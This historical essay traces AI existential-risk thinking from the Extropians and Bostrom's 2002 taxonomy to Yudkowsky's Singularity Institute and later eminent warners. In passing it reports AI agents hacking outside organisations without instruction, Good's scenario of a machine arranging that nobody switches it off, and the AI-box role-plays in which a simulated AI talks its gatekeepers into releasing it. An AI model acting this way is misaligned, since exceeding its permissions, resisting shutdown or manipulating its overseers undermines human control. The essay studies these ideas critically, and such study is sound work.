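# How AI risk gained academic standing: the Extropians, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the experts who followed

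## Transhumanists, existential risk and what makes a speaker credible

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the 1990s the people who warned of it most insistently were mostly transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of human lifespan, intelligence and bodies. Two universities later housed institutes that studied the risk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran from 2005 to 2024, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates from 2012. By 2026 university professors, Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were also warning of the risk. The core of the argument changed much less over those years than the kinds of people making it.

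In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, organised a debate about the "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, used that word for the break in history that superhuman intelligence would bring. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson invited to comment, including the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen of the 34 commented. The debate then continued for two weeks on the email list of the Extropians, a mostly libertarian and optimistic transhumanist movement, where anyone could join in. One subscriber, Eliezer Yudkowsky, summed up the quarrel in mock-biblical verse, writing that many of the debaters had only an amateur's grasp of one another's fields and that each trusted his own field above the rest.

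In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, received the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. According to *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he did so because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Subscribers to the 1998 list would have found that fear familiar, but they would not have heard it from a Fields medallist.

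### Existential risk and superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and one of Hanson's invitees, gave the subject its standard vocabulary. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

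Bostrom's example of extinction by AI is a machine with a badly chosen goal. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. His example of survival with lost potential involves no deaths. A religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world, uses surveillance or mind control to make itself immune to revolt, and permanently stops technological progress.

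The second example depends on a transhumanist premise. In Bostrom's account, such a government destroys the chance to develop into "posthumanity". A reader who sees no great loss in human beings staying roughly as they are is unlikely to rank that outcome beside extinction, and can accept the extinction half of the definition while rejecting the other. Many writers also use a broader term, global catastrophic risk, for very great harm worldwide, whether or not it threatens extinction. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would qualify.

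Bostrom defined risk relative to what people know at the time. He counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. He thought it misguided to put the overall chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, but called this a subjective opinion. At that point, a badly programmed superintelligence came only fourth in his rough ordering of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

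A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every field, including scientific research, planning and persuasion as well as calculation. A chess computer does not qualify because it surpasses people at only one task.

### The argument in outline

Versions differ, but most people who fear extinction from AI reason roughly as follows:

1. Machines can in principle match human intelligence and then exceed it.
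2. People will build such machines, because the rewards for doing so are very large.
3. A machine that is good at research can help to design its successors, so its lead over human beings could become wide, and perhaps quickly.
4. High intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. Designers may fail to specify what they really want, and a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid interruption.
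5. If a system of this kind has the wrong goals and people can no longer correct it, humanity may lose control for good, and may die out.

Much of the dispute concerns speed and goals. In the 1998 debate, Hanson argued against the idea of runaway acceleration. He said that doubling the number of computer researchers would not halve the time hardware takes to double in speed, so adding artificial researchers need not cause runaway acceleration either. If he is right, people will have longer to notice and fix mistakes, which weakens the case for a sudden catastrophe, though a slow loss of control remains possible.

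The objection about goals is that a machine would have to want to kill people, and it is far from clear that machines want anything. Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 1998, put this to Yudkowsky in a three-hour conversation recorded in January 2025 but never published. Gowers now counts it among the arguments that come to mind first and have well-known rejoinders. The usual rejoinder is that a machine could be dangerous without malice or feeling. A chess program works towards checkmate whether or not it wants anything, and the machine in Bostrom's example dismantles the planet without any ill will towards the people on it.

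BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which their internal AI agents hacked outside organisations without explicit instruction. Such cases support the claim that capable systems can act against their makers' intentions. They are much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of such systems, which is what would turn an accident into an existential risk.

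### Credential, affiliation and record

Few people can check every step of an argument that draws on computer science, philosophy and economics. Listeners therefore judge the argument by who is speaking, and they tend to conflate the speaker's qualifications, record of being right and employer's name.

A credential is a formal mark of competence that belongs to a person, such as a doctorate, a chair or a prize. Tsimerman keeps his medal wherever he works, but he earned it for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a problem in number theory and geometry. The machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni acknowledged his talent but doubted that it would transfer, comparing OpenAI's plan to employ him with "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Gowers is more hopeful and thinks mathematical training suits people well to working on AI risk.

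While it lasts, an affiliation ties a speaker to an institution whose reputation may influence how an audience receives a claim. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "Oxford University" under his name, but it appeared in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, so a reader's first impression could depend on which name they noticed. Tsimerman soon made plans outside established institutions, announcing the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September 2026. Its scientific director has one of the strongest credentials in science, but according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute belongs to no university or company and will bypass peer review when speed requires it.

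People build a record of being right by making forecasts or producing results that others can check, and that record can be much better or worse than their credentials suggest. The statistician I. J. Good, another of Hanson's invitees, wrote in 1965 that a machine far beyond human intelligence would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Few people at the time were better qualified to guess, but he was wrong about the date. Predictions of extinction are especially hard to build a record on, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, and a decade of survival is only weak evidence against an estimate of 25 percent spread over a century or two. Claims about intermediate steps (what AI systems will be able to do by a given year, or how they will misbehave) are easier to test.

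Gowers's account suggests that standing gets a speaker a hearing more readily than it gets agreement. He agreed to join the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute when Tsimerman asked him, although he says he was no expert and did not know how worried to be. He also decided then to think harder about the subject, knowing that many very intelligent people were more worried than he was. Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, appears to understand the value of standing well. Although he had been making the argument for some two decades longer than Geoffrey Hinton, he appealed publicly in November 2024 for a well-known scientist who would press him to explain why "credible people like Hinton" held the view. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had won a Nobel Prize the month before.

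Sociologists have studied how groups win and defend this kind of authority. In 1983 Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary work for the arguments people use to separate science from what they say is not science. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who drew the boundary differently for different rivals. Tyndall praised science as practical and tied to observation when he argued against the clergy, but as pure knowledge sought for its own sake when he argued against engineers. A computer scientist who dismisses AI extinction as science fiction is doing boundary work, and so is a worried researcher who insists that the subject is now a rigorous technical field. Either may be correct, because calling an argument boundary work doesn't settle whether it is right.

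An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about how their subject works. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives the example of the nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They believed that one superpower's missile defences would push the other into building more missiles, and they wanted both sides to limit such defences. Belfield, who worked at CSER, uses the political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross's list of conditions under which such communities persuade governments. The issue should be uncertain and prominent, and the experts need access to decision-makers, respected data and aims that fit existing institutions. It helps if they arrive early, while the questions still look technical, and are more credible and more united than the opposition. Belfield judged that the AI researchers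 who campaigned on weapons and ethics between 2013 and 2019 met most of these conditions. Those who had warned about machine intelligence before them mostly failed to meet the conditions.

### Warnings from Turing to Posner

Worry about machines taking over is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) begins a timeline of such ideas with the writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for a war to the death against machines. Luke Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's research organisation when he compiled it, so he had an interest in finding respectable precedents. One reader commented beneath the post that he was cherry-picking and had ignored the sceptics, whom the reader believed to be the vast majority of qualified people. The quotations are good evidence that eminent people voiced the worry, but poor evidence of what their colleagues thought.

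In 1951, nobody had better credentials to speak about machine intelligence than Alan Turing. In a talk he chose to call *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) told a BBC discussion programme in Manchester that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The programme's regular panel included Max Newman, the university's professor of mathematics, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, another BBC talk that year, Turing said that most scientists probably thought the phrase "mechanical brains" was a newspaper stunt. He also suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said that humans as a species would still feel humbled.

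Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about machines in the journal *Science* in 1960. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces present-day concern that AI could cause human extinction partly to cybernetics and partly to transhumanism, and quotes Wiener's fear that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. Wiener's central point was that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote a celebrated program that learned to play checkers, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He argued that machines have no will of their own and do only what people have put into them. Both men were leading authorities, so readers could not have settled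 the matter by comparing their credentials.

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war. In 1959 he described how a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, producing an "explosion" that would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He called this an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper in the academic series *Advances in Computers*. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent" machine early. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. By 1970 he had also described how a machine could keep people from switching off its power. It could recommend its own operators, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

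After Good, the best-known warnings came from people who did not work on machine intelligence and treated it as one hazard among many. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, surveyed the threats to humanity in *The End of the World* (1996). He put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 30 percent, a figure that spread more widely than his reasoning. He relied partly on the doomsday argument, which holds that people alive now would be surprisingly early members of the species if humanity had a vast future, so our position is some evidence that the future is short. Bostrom drew on Leslie's book in 2002 but thought it a mistake to apply the doomsday argument to our actual situation.

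Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had credibility as an engineer and a senior figure at a large computer company. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, he argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology pose a danger that nuclear weapons do not, because they could copy themselves and small groups could misuse them. He proposed that researchers abandon some lines of work altogether. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations adopt technology, replied that Joy had tunnel vision and had left out the social forces that slow and redirect inventions.

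Martin Rees was Astronomer Royal and a Cambridge professor, and later helped found CSER. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. He was mostly concerned with engineered disease and terrorism, and civilisation could collapse without humanity going extinct. He also bet a thousand dollars that a biological accident or attack would have killed a million people by 2020. COVID-19 killed many more than that, but whether that proves him right depends on the virus's disputed origin.

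Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He conservatively put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, so a one-in-ten-million annual chance of extinction has an expected cost of $60 million a year, enough to justify real spending on prevention. He covered superintelligent robots alongside asteroids, climate change and particle-accelerator accidents. He had no technical standing on any of these, but he was an expert in how institutions should weigh dangers they understand poorly.

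### Why no field followed

The subject was a sideline for all of these writers. Turing spent his last years largely on mathematical biology and died in 1954. Good remained a statistician, Rees an astronomer and Posner a judge. In 1970 Good wrote that someone should start an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. No such association appeared in the 1970s.

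Of the conditions that Belfield borrows from Cross, the early warnings were weakest on data, prominence and unity. Some of the speakers had excellent access to people in power. But the computers of the 1960s and 1970s could do so little that the danger looked remote, and they showed no dangerous behaviour that anyone could measure. The writers also disagreed about what to do. Wiener wanted care in choosing machines' purposes, Joy wanted whole lines of research abandoned, and Posner wanted better accounting. A graduate student convinced by one of these books would have found no shared method, no journal and no obvious next paper to write.

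In 2002 Bostrom found it surprising that so little systematic work existed. He suggested that the relevant technologies were only recently understood, that the subject was unavoidably speculative and crossed many disciplines, and that people dislike thinking about depressing things. He did not mention the possible risk to a scholar's reputation. Turing's talk of heresy suggests that this risk was real, although eminence seems to have protected scholars well. Rees was already a famous astronomer when he wrote one alarming book, *Our Final Century*, and he became president of the Royal Society two years later. But a field needs younger people who will stake their whole careers on its questions, and in the 1990s those most willing to do so had little academic reputation to lose.

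## 1988 to 2004: the Extropians and the first organised worry about AI

People first organised around the dangers of AI in a movement that began by celebrating technology. Max O'Connor, from Bristol, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. As McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, he also became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American organisation that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, where he met Tom Bell, another graduate student. O'Connor renamed himself Max More, to remind himself always to improve, and Bell wrote as T. O. (Tom) Morrow. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down, and called their philosophy extropianism.

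More and Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in the late summer of 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) gives a print run of 50 copies and describes the contents as a wild mixture of life extension, space exploration, machine intelligence and "uploading", the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. An email list followed in 1991. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the founding of the Extropy Institute, the pair's non-profit behind the list, to 1992, but the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990. The institute held its first conference in 1994 in Sunnyvale, California, where the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote speech on how robots would inevitably supersede human beings.

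When McClellan visited the following year for the *Observer*, a British newspaper, the institute was an upstairs office in More's flat. About 360 people had paid for membership, another 500 read the list, and More admitted that money was very tight. The *Observer* called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan described their special handshake, their invented names and More's proposal to privatise the air. He also wrote that scientists in respectable American laboratories discussed the same ideas among themselves. If so, the ideas had a poor reputation partly because of their association with the Extropians.

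The list mattered more than the office. Hughes, a sociologist, reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002) that most people who thought of themselves as extropians never met another one in person. He also gives the results of a poll of members in early 2002, in which more than 80 percent were men, more than half were under 30, and 56 percent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Some women left because of what he calls an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. Bostrom, a subscriber in the 1990s, admits that saying the quality of such lists varied is "putting it mildly", but he thinks the best exchanges were far ahead of anything in print. The list had no referees, so a teenager could argue with a professor on equal terms, and people whom a journal would have turned away could take part. The lack of referees also meant that winning an argument there earned nobody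 any standing elsewhere.

### Why superhuman AI looked like good news

In July 1996, when the list moved to a new server, its president posted the movement's creed for the benefit of newer subscribers. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, set out five commitments:

- **Boundless expansion:** seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and an end to political, cultural, biological and psychological limits.
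- **Self-transformation:** continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement, including changes to one's own brain and body.
- **Dynamic optimism:** expecting good results and acting to bring them about, as opposed to waiting for them or despairing.
- **Intelligent technology:** using science to overcome the limits that biology and culture impose.
- **Spontaneous order:** preferring markets and voluntary cooperation to central direction.

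A person who held all five had little reason to fear superhuman AI. More listed AI among the technologies that would transform life for the better, and he expected people to end up "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". On that view, future superhuman minds would be improved versions of ourselves, so it would make little sense to ask whether they would turn against humanity.

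The principles also taught members to distrust predictions of disaster. More accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and trying to strangle progress. His reading list included Julian Simon, the economist who argued that human ingenuity would keep resources from running out. Forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s had predicted mass famines that did not come, which gave extropians a reason to doubt anyone who warned that a new machine might end the world. But the failed predictions concerned food and minerals, and they were little evidence about machines more intelligent than people, which nobody had ever built.

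Even an extropian who worried about AI would have found few acceptable remedies. More wrote that no group of experts could understand and control an economy or a society, and he opposed using the state to impose anyone's judgement of whether a technology was safe. But if a single badly designed machine could kill everyone, letting each laboratory experiment freely is dangerous, and preventing the disaster probably requires some authority over all of them. Extropians had political reasons to dislike that conclusion before anyone had examined it.

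The Extropians' creed was less reckless than its slogans. Max More favoured the "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and told members to take pride in learning from their errors. He noted that only "some of us" expected a Singularity. In autumn 1998 he asked the list to criticise a new draft of the principles. *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) replaced "spontaneous order" with the milder "open society".

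Hughes nevertheless observed that when subscribers raised catastrophic consequences, others generally dismissed them as easy to fix or worth the risk. He belonged to a rival, more left-wing branch of transhumanism, so he had a motive to portray the extropians as complacent. But Yudkowsky, who argued alongside the technophiles for years, describes having thought in much the same way.

Moravec, who sat on the Extropy Institute's board, was an extreme optimist. When a critic asked him about the social effects of robots, he replied that these effects were largely irrelevant, because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". He cared about what would remain in the long run. He accepted most of the factual premises of the later argument for AI risk. He expected machines to surpass people and thought that people might not last, but he regarded the machines as worthy heirs.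 His position shows that much of the dispute was about values, since anyone who calls the same future a catastrophe has to explain what would be missing from it.

### Hanson, Sandberg and Bostrom

In his history, Bostrom names Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg among the more thoughtful regulars in the transhumanist circles of the mid-1990s. Hanson, Sandberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky began from very different positions, and all four kept pursuing the list's questions into the next decade.

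Hanson had the most practical experience of AI. He took master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science at the University of Chicago, spent nine years on research in AI and related fields at Lockheed and NASA, and then retrained as a social scientist. He received a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology in 1997 and became an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University in 1999. While Hanson was still a doctoral student, McClellan called him "chief among the thinkers" of *Extropy*. Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific questions, so that people would lose money for being wrong. In a 1994 essay for the magazine, he asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy human minds before they learned to write artificial ones. He argued that employers could copy a good worker as often as they liked, so wages would fall towards the cost of running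 another copy. He expected enormous change, but he expected it to come through economic competition, which fits the doubts he raised in 1998 about a sudden runaway.

Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden for most of this period, and founded Aleph, a Swedish transhumanist group. In 1994 he pointed out that transhumanism could combine with almost any politics, and that the libertarian version dominated the internet because it had organised its followers best. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, he was especially interested in whole-brain emulation, or uploading. If it produced the first superhuman minds, they would start out with human memories and values, so nobody would have to write their goals from scratch. However, one enhanced person with overwhelming power could still be dangerous. By 2004 Sandberg had recently finished a doctorate in computational neuroscience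 at Stockholm, but he had no academic post in the study of the future because hardly any existed.

Bostrom left school to study at home in Sweden, took a first degree at Gothenburg that combined philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, and then did postgraduate work in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. He received a doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000 and then taught at Yale. He had joined the Extropians' list in the 1990s, and a racist email he sent to it in 1996 came to light in 2023, damaging both him and his Oxford institute. In a 1998 paper he argued for taking seriously the possibility of superhuman AI in the first decades of the new century. He shared the Extropians' timetable but, unlike many of them, treated the outcome as open.

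Bostrom gained his standing among philosophers through a second line of work, which readers could accept without believing anything about robots or immortality. He studied observation selection effects, the ways evidence can mislead us because it can only be gathered where observers exist. He published on them in *Mind* and *Synthese*, two leading philosophy journals, and in a 2002 book from the academic publisher Routledge.

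### How Yudkowsky came to fear what he wanted to build

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, left high school to teach himself. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he traces his early outlook to Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources, which he read when he was nine. He came to see history as a long fight between scientists and engineers and the kind of people who had once opposed vaccination and anaesthetics. Anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits struck him as seeking applause or secretly wanting regulation. At 17 he wrote an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", and two years later he wrote the first version of a design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI".

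Yudkowsky dates his first doubts, which concerned nanotechnology, to 1997 or 1998. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which was on More's reading list, had described machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Yudkowsky's fellow technophiles were debating whether such machines would favour attackers or defenders, and some thought defence would be easy because people could build impregnable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear bomb, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can inspect and control every digit. During the argument he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake.

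He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so work on it should go "full steam ahead". He later remarked that he had already been planning to do that and had merely found a new reason for it.

He also argued that a superintelligence would need no special precautions. If some things really are right and others wrong, a mind far more intelligent than ours will probably discover which. If nothing is really right or wrong, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one. He concluded that he should build it in either case. The first half of the argument works only if a mind that knows what is right will also do it. The second half requires that people's lives and wishes don't matter unless some moral fact independent of people makes them matter. Many philosophers who doubt that there are such facts would still object strongly to extinction.

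*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works towards it. In February 2000 the first message went out on Yudkowsky's new mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling an idea about the future was, and subscribers were expected to be comfortable with such ideas already. He had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' list. In July the two of them and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta.

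The institute first aimed to build a self-improving AI, which its founder, Yudkowsky, would soon fear. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's present name, the institute's tax forms stated that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean that the machine would be good for people and stay so as it rewrote itself. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design such a machine, and in July the institute announced Flare, a new programming language to help write one.

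Sometime between 2000 and 2003 he changed his mind about morality, realising that the machine's intelligence would not supply its goals. If a superintelligence did what is right, and someone slightly altered the part that chooses its actions, it would still know everything it knew before, including what people think is right, but it would act differently. Its intelligence would not make it undo the change, because it would judge any repair by the goals it now had. If so, the designers have to get the goals right themselves, and a mistake could be fatal.

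In 2002 Yudkowsky also tried to show that locking up such a machine would not be enough. In his AI-box experiment, he played an AI that could communicate only by text, while a volunteer played a gatekeeper determined to keep it confined. He persuaded one gatekeeper to release him in March and another in July. The second was David McFadzean, who had run the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky never published the conversations. Two role-plays among acquaintances prove little about real machines, but they count against the claim that a sensible person could simply refuse.

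Late in 2002 Yudkowsky decided he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes this as realising that a person can argue for the best course of action, follow it and still be killed, because the argument does not change how nature works. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. That April he told SL4 that it needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality, apparently to attract them. In 2004 he published a proposal that a superintelligence should aim at whatever humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

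Yudkowsky wrote these recollections in 2008 as lessons for his readers, so he may have exaggerated how wrong he had been. Documents from the time nevertheless support the main outline. The principles of January 2000 call for superintelligence with none of his later dread. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations trying to raise human intelligence instead, but that nobody would pay for it and computers kept getting faster. The tax forms complicate the story, because they gave the purpose as creating a self-improving AI until 2006, several years after he had concluded that he was not ready to make one.

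In the comments on the 2008 essay, the AI researcher Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, pointed out an obvious weakness in Yudkowsky's new position. Legg thought that making an AI safe would take longer than making a powerful one, so a small group that insisted on solving safety first would lose the race and have no effect on the outcome. Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added to a finished machine, because the whole design had to be about doing the right thing. If both were right, the careful group would lose and the winner's machine would be unsafe, which was a reason to persuade or restrain everyone else. Yudkowsky's institute, with its handful of staff and Extropian origins, was badly placed to do either.

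### The World Transhumanist Association

By the late 1990s some transhumanists wanted to separate their ideas from the Extropians' reputation. Hughes thought a reputation as an "elitist, kooky cult" would put off even biotechnology and computer firms that shared the Extropians' political interests. European members tended to be less libertarian and disliked the vicious attacks on anyone who dissented.

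Early in 1998 Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. (Hughes dates the founding to 1997.) Bostrom writes in his own history that they wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views and a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism", free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

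They did this by imitating the forms of scholarship. The association produced a declaration and a long list of questions and answers, on which more than fifty people commented. Max More contributed to both documents, so the association did not break completely with the Extropians. It also started the peer-reviewed *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which removed the movement's name from the title. Hughes says that the academics who joined hoped to win recognition for transhumanism as a discipline. He was involved himself, becoming the association's secretary after he met Bostrom and the Toronto philosopher Mark Walker in 2001. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work.

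The declaration changed the treatment of risk as well as the tone. It said that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through needless fear and prohibition, but also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". More's 1996 principles had mocked prophets of doom, but a founding statement of transhumanism now treated extinction as something to plan against. The declaration still held that openness to technology gave people better chances than bans.

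The journal could give transhumanists only limited respectability, because they had founded it, edited it and wrote much of it. Refereeing can catch errors, but referees who share an author's basic assumptions are unlikely to challenge them, and philosophers outside the movement had little reason to read the result. The association gave its members practice in academic writing but could not give them a university affiliation, and the most influential article in its journal came from someone who already had one.

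### "Existential Risks" as a document

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, published his paper on existential risks in the journal in March 2002. He had read an earlier version in April 2001 at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology. In the paper, Bostrom thanked Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute and the philosopher John Leslie, and mentioned discussions with Bill Joy and the ethicist Peter Singer. He cited *Science* and *Physical Review* alongside *Extropy* and the Transhumanist FAQ. For further analysis of a badly programmed superintelligence, he referred readers to a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* by Yudkowsky, who was 22 and self-taught and had put the draft on the web himself.

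The paper sorts existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper:

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone deliberately releases self-copying nanorobots |
| Crunch | People survive, but can never become posthuman | Civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild its technology |
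| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arrives, but a very narrow and undesirable one | One uploaded person makes himself superintelligent and takes over |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Competition favours beings that never play or enjoy anything |

Three of the four definitions depend on posthumanity, by which Bostrom meant a society of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours. This supports Beard and Torres (2024), who describe the first phase of research on existential risk as built on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview. Torres, a leading critic of the movement, also co-authored the charge that later institutes concealed such origins, but Bostrom did not conceal them in this paper. He considered whether a safe and complete transition to posthumanity would count as an existential disaster if it took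 eighty years. He reasoned that it would if we define a desirable future by reference to people now alive, because most of them would be dead by then. He left open whether we should define it that way.

He listed "dysgenic" pressures, the worry that intellectually gifted people have fewer children, among the possible crunches. He thought the danger slight, since measured IQ had been rising and natural selection works far too slowly to matter. Critics have since read the entry in light of his 1996 email.

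Bangs are the exception to the transhumanist pattern, and Bostrom put his example of the calculating superintelligence in this class. But his definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" where most people would say "humanity". If machines replaced us and flourished, as Moravec hoped, intelligent life from Earth would continue and no bang would have occurred. The result could be a shriek, a whimper or no disaster at all, depending on what the machines were like. This let Bostrom treat Moravec's future as a possible catastrophe without assuming that only biological humans matter.

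Superintelligence also appears among the shrieks. A flawed machine might take over and carry out its mistaken goals, or a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on everyone. In the second case the machine does exactly what its owners intend, so solving Yudkowsky's problem of Friendliness would not prevent it. Bostrom thought the version best known from films, a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability, was extremely improbable.

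He then recommended developing superintelligence early. He based this on a principle he called differential technological development, which holds that since nobody can reliably stop a profitable technology, governments and researchers should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. He counted superintelligence as protective because it could quickly design defences against hostile nanorobots, while nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

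Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion in about 1998, and it depends on the same two assumptions. The first is that self-copying nanorobots were close enough to be the more urgent threat. They have still not appeared, and Bostrom conceded in 2005 that little of the money going into nanotechnology paid for machines of Drexler's kind. The second is that waiting would not make a superintelligence much safer. If researchers could use extra years to learn how to specify its goals, rushing would add a danger that the argument leaves out. By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, had become more cautious about when to build superintelligence than Bostrom, a philosopher at Yale, had been in print that spring.

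Bostrom's other recommendations also departed from Extropian politics. He wanted an international framework to share the costs of prevention, better surveillance, and a readiness to use force, without waiting for broad agreement, against a country that refused controls on lethal nanotechnology. All of these were hard to reconcile with More's fifth principle. Bostrom also wrote that scholars had published more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risk, and that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research. That was a modest sum for a philanthropist, but there would have to be an institution to receive it.

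In the journal's version, Bostrom gives his address as the Department of Philosophy at Yale. The copy on his own website later changed this to "Oxford University", though Oxford's repository has a note that he was at Yale when the article came out. The affiliation doesn't affect the strength of the argument, but the change shows how easily a university's reputation can become attached to work done elsewhere, in this case work that grew largely out of a mailing list and a nanotechnology society.

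By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. That year the *Philosophical Quarterly*, a mainstream journal, published his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. He also replaced the mathematical problem in his example of a misguided superintelligence with a more memorable task, making paperclips. He remained open about his old associations, and in April 2005 the transhumanists' journal printed his history of their movement, which he signed from the Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford University.

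## 2005 to 2013: making the case from inside Oxford and from outside any university

Bostrom called for more research on existential risk in a 2002 paper, and three years later he found a donor, James Martin. Martin was an IT entrepreneur turned futurist who had written more than a hundred books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. He believed the twenty-first century would be "make or break" for humanity, and he wanted Oxford to study it.

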